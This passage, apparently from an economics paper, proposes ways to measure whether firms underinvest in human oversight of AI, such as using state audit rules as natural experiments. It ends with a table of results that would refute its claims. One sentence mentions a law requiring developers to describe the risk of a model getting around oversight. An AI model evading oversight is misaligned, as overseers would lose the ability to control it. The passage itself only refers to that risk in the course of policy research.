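Baslandze and colleagues' survey of finance executives covers AI use and spending, so adding questions about oversight spending could be cheap. The tests would require access to the firms themselves. An independent organization could run them the same way at every firm and keep each firm's results confidential. Firms that volunteered would probably be more careful than average, so the study might still make oversight look better than it is.

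Tracking the same firms over time would show whether oversight grew before or after AI use. It wouldn't be enough to show what oversight achieves, because a firm may hire reviewers when it expects trouble, and careful firms might then seem to have more losses. To measure the effect of oversight, researchers need a change in it that is unrelated to a particular firm's problems, such as one caused by a new law.

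Suppose some US states start requiring yearly audits of AI used in insurance. An insurer that does 60 percent of its business in those states is more exposed than one that does 10 percent there. Researchers could compare how oversight and losses change at more and less exposed insurers. They should calculate exposure from where insurers did business before the rule, since some might later shift business to other states to avoid it. Trebbi and colleagues used a similar method, based on firms' different exposure to changes in federal agencies' requirements and inspections.

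Suppose the rule led the more exposed insurers to spend $150,000 more a year on oversight, and this reduced their own losses by $120,000 and claimants' losses by $180,000. The extra oversight would be worth its cost to society but not to the insurers. This is the same comparison as for the single reviewer, but based on the actual behavior of many firms.

Researchers could learn different things from audit rules and liability rules. An audit rule forces firms to increase oversight, so researchers can use it to measure what the additional oversight achieves. A liability rule makes firms pay for more of the harm they cause. If they respond by improving oversight, that suggests they had previously given too little weight to other people's losses. They might also respond by using less AI, as in Choi's model, so researchers would need to measure changes in both oversight and AI use.

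Some new laws would not help measure underinvestment in oversight. According to Chan and colleagues, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers of the most advanced AI to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law covers too few companies for a statistical comparison, and a company could comply by describing what it already does.

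Comparing whole countries is also unlikely to work well. Indeed's Hiring Lab found no clear relationship between the strength of countries' AI regulation and how often job postings mentioned responsible AI. The lab suggests that multinational companies may use the same job advertisement everywhere, in which case one country's law could affect postings in another.

Lawmakers may adopt an audit rule because losses are already rising in their state, so researchers should check that more and less exposed firms had similar trends before the rule. They should rely more on planted errors and rechecked samples than on reported incidents, because the rule could increase reporting even if failures became less common.

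The study would measure ordinary errors better than disasters. Following 500 firms for five years would give 2,500 yearly observations. If half came from firms with weak oversight and a 1 percent yearly chance of a major failure, researchers would expect about 12 major failures in that half, and about 6 in the other half if strong oversight halved the risk. A difference that small could easily be luck, even though halving the risk of disaster might be the most valuable thing oversight does.

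### Results that would refute each claim

A study that merely fails to find an effect doesn't refute a claim, because the effect may be too small for the study to detect. The margin of error would have to be narrow enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter. With that condition, the following results would count as refutations for the kinds of firms and failures in the study:

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
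|---|---|
| Oversight complements AI | When a rule strengthens firms' oversight, they gain no more from additional AI than similar firms with weaker oversight, after counting both extra output and avoided losses. |
| Oversight is intangible capital | When firms stop spending on oversight, their detection of planted errors falls at once to what it would be if they had never invested. The claim would also fail if nearly all the lasting value were in physical equipment. |
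| Oversight lags behind AI use | As firms' AI use grows, they keep catching at least the same share of planted errors and halting their AI as quickly as before. |
| Firms underinvest in oversight | The extra oversight that a rule requires costs more than all the losses it prevents, including other people's. If it costs more than only the firm's own savings, this refutes private but not social underinvestment. |
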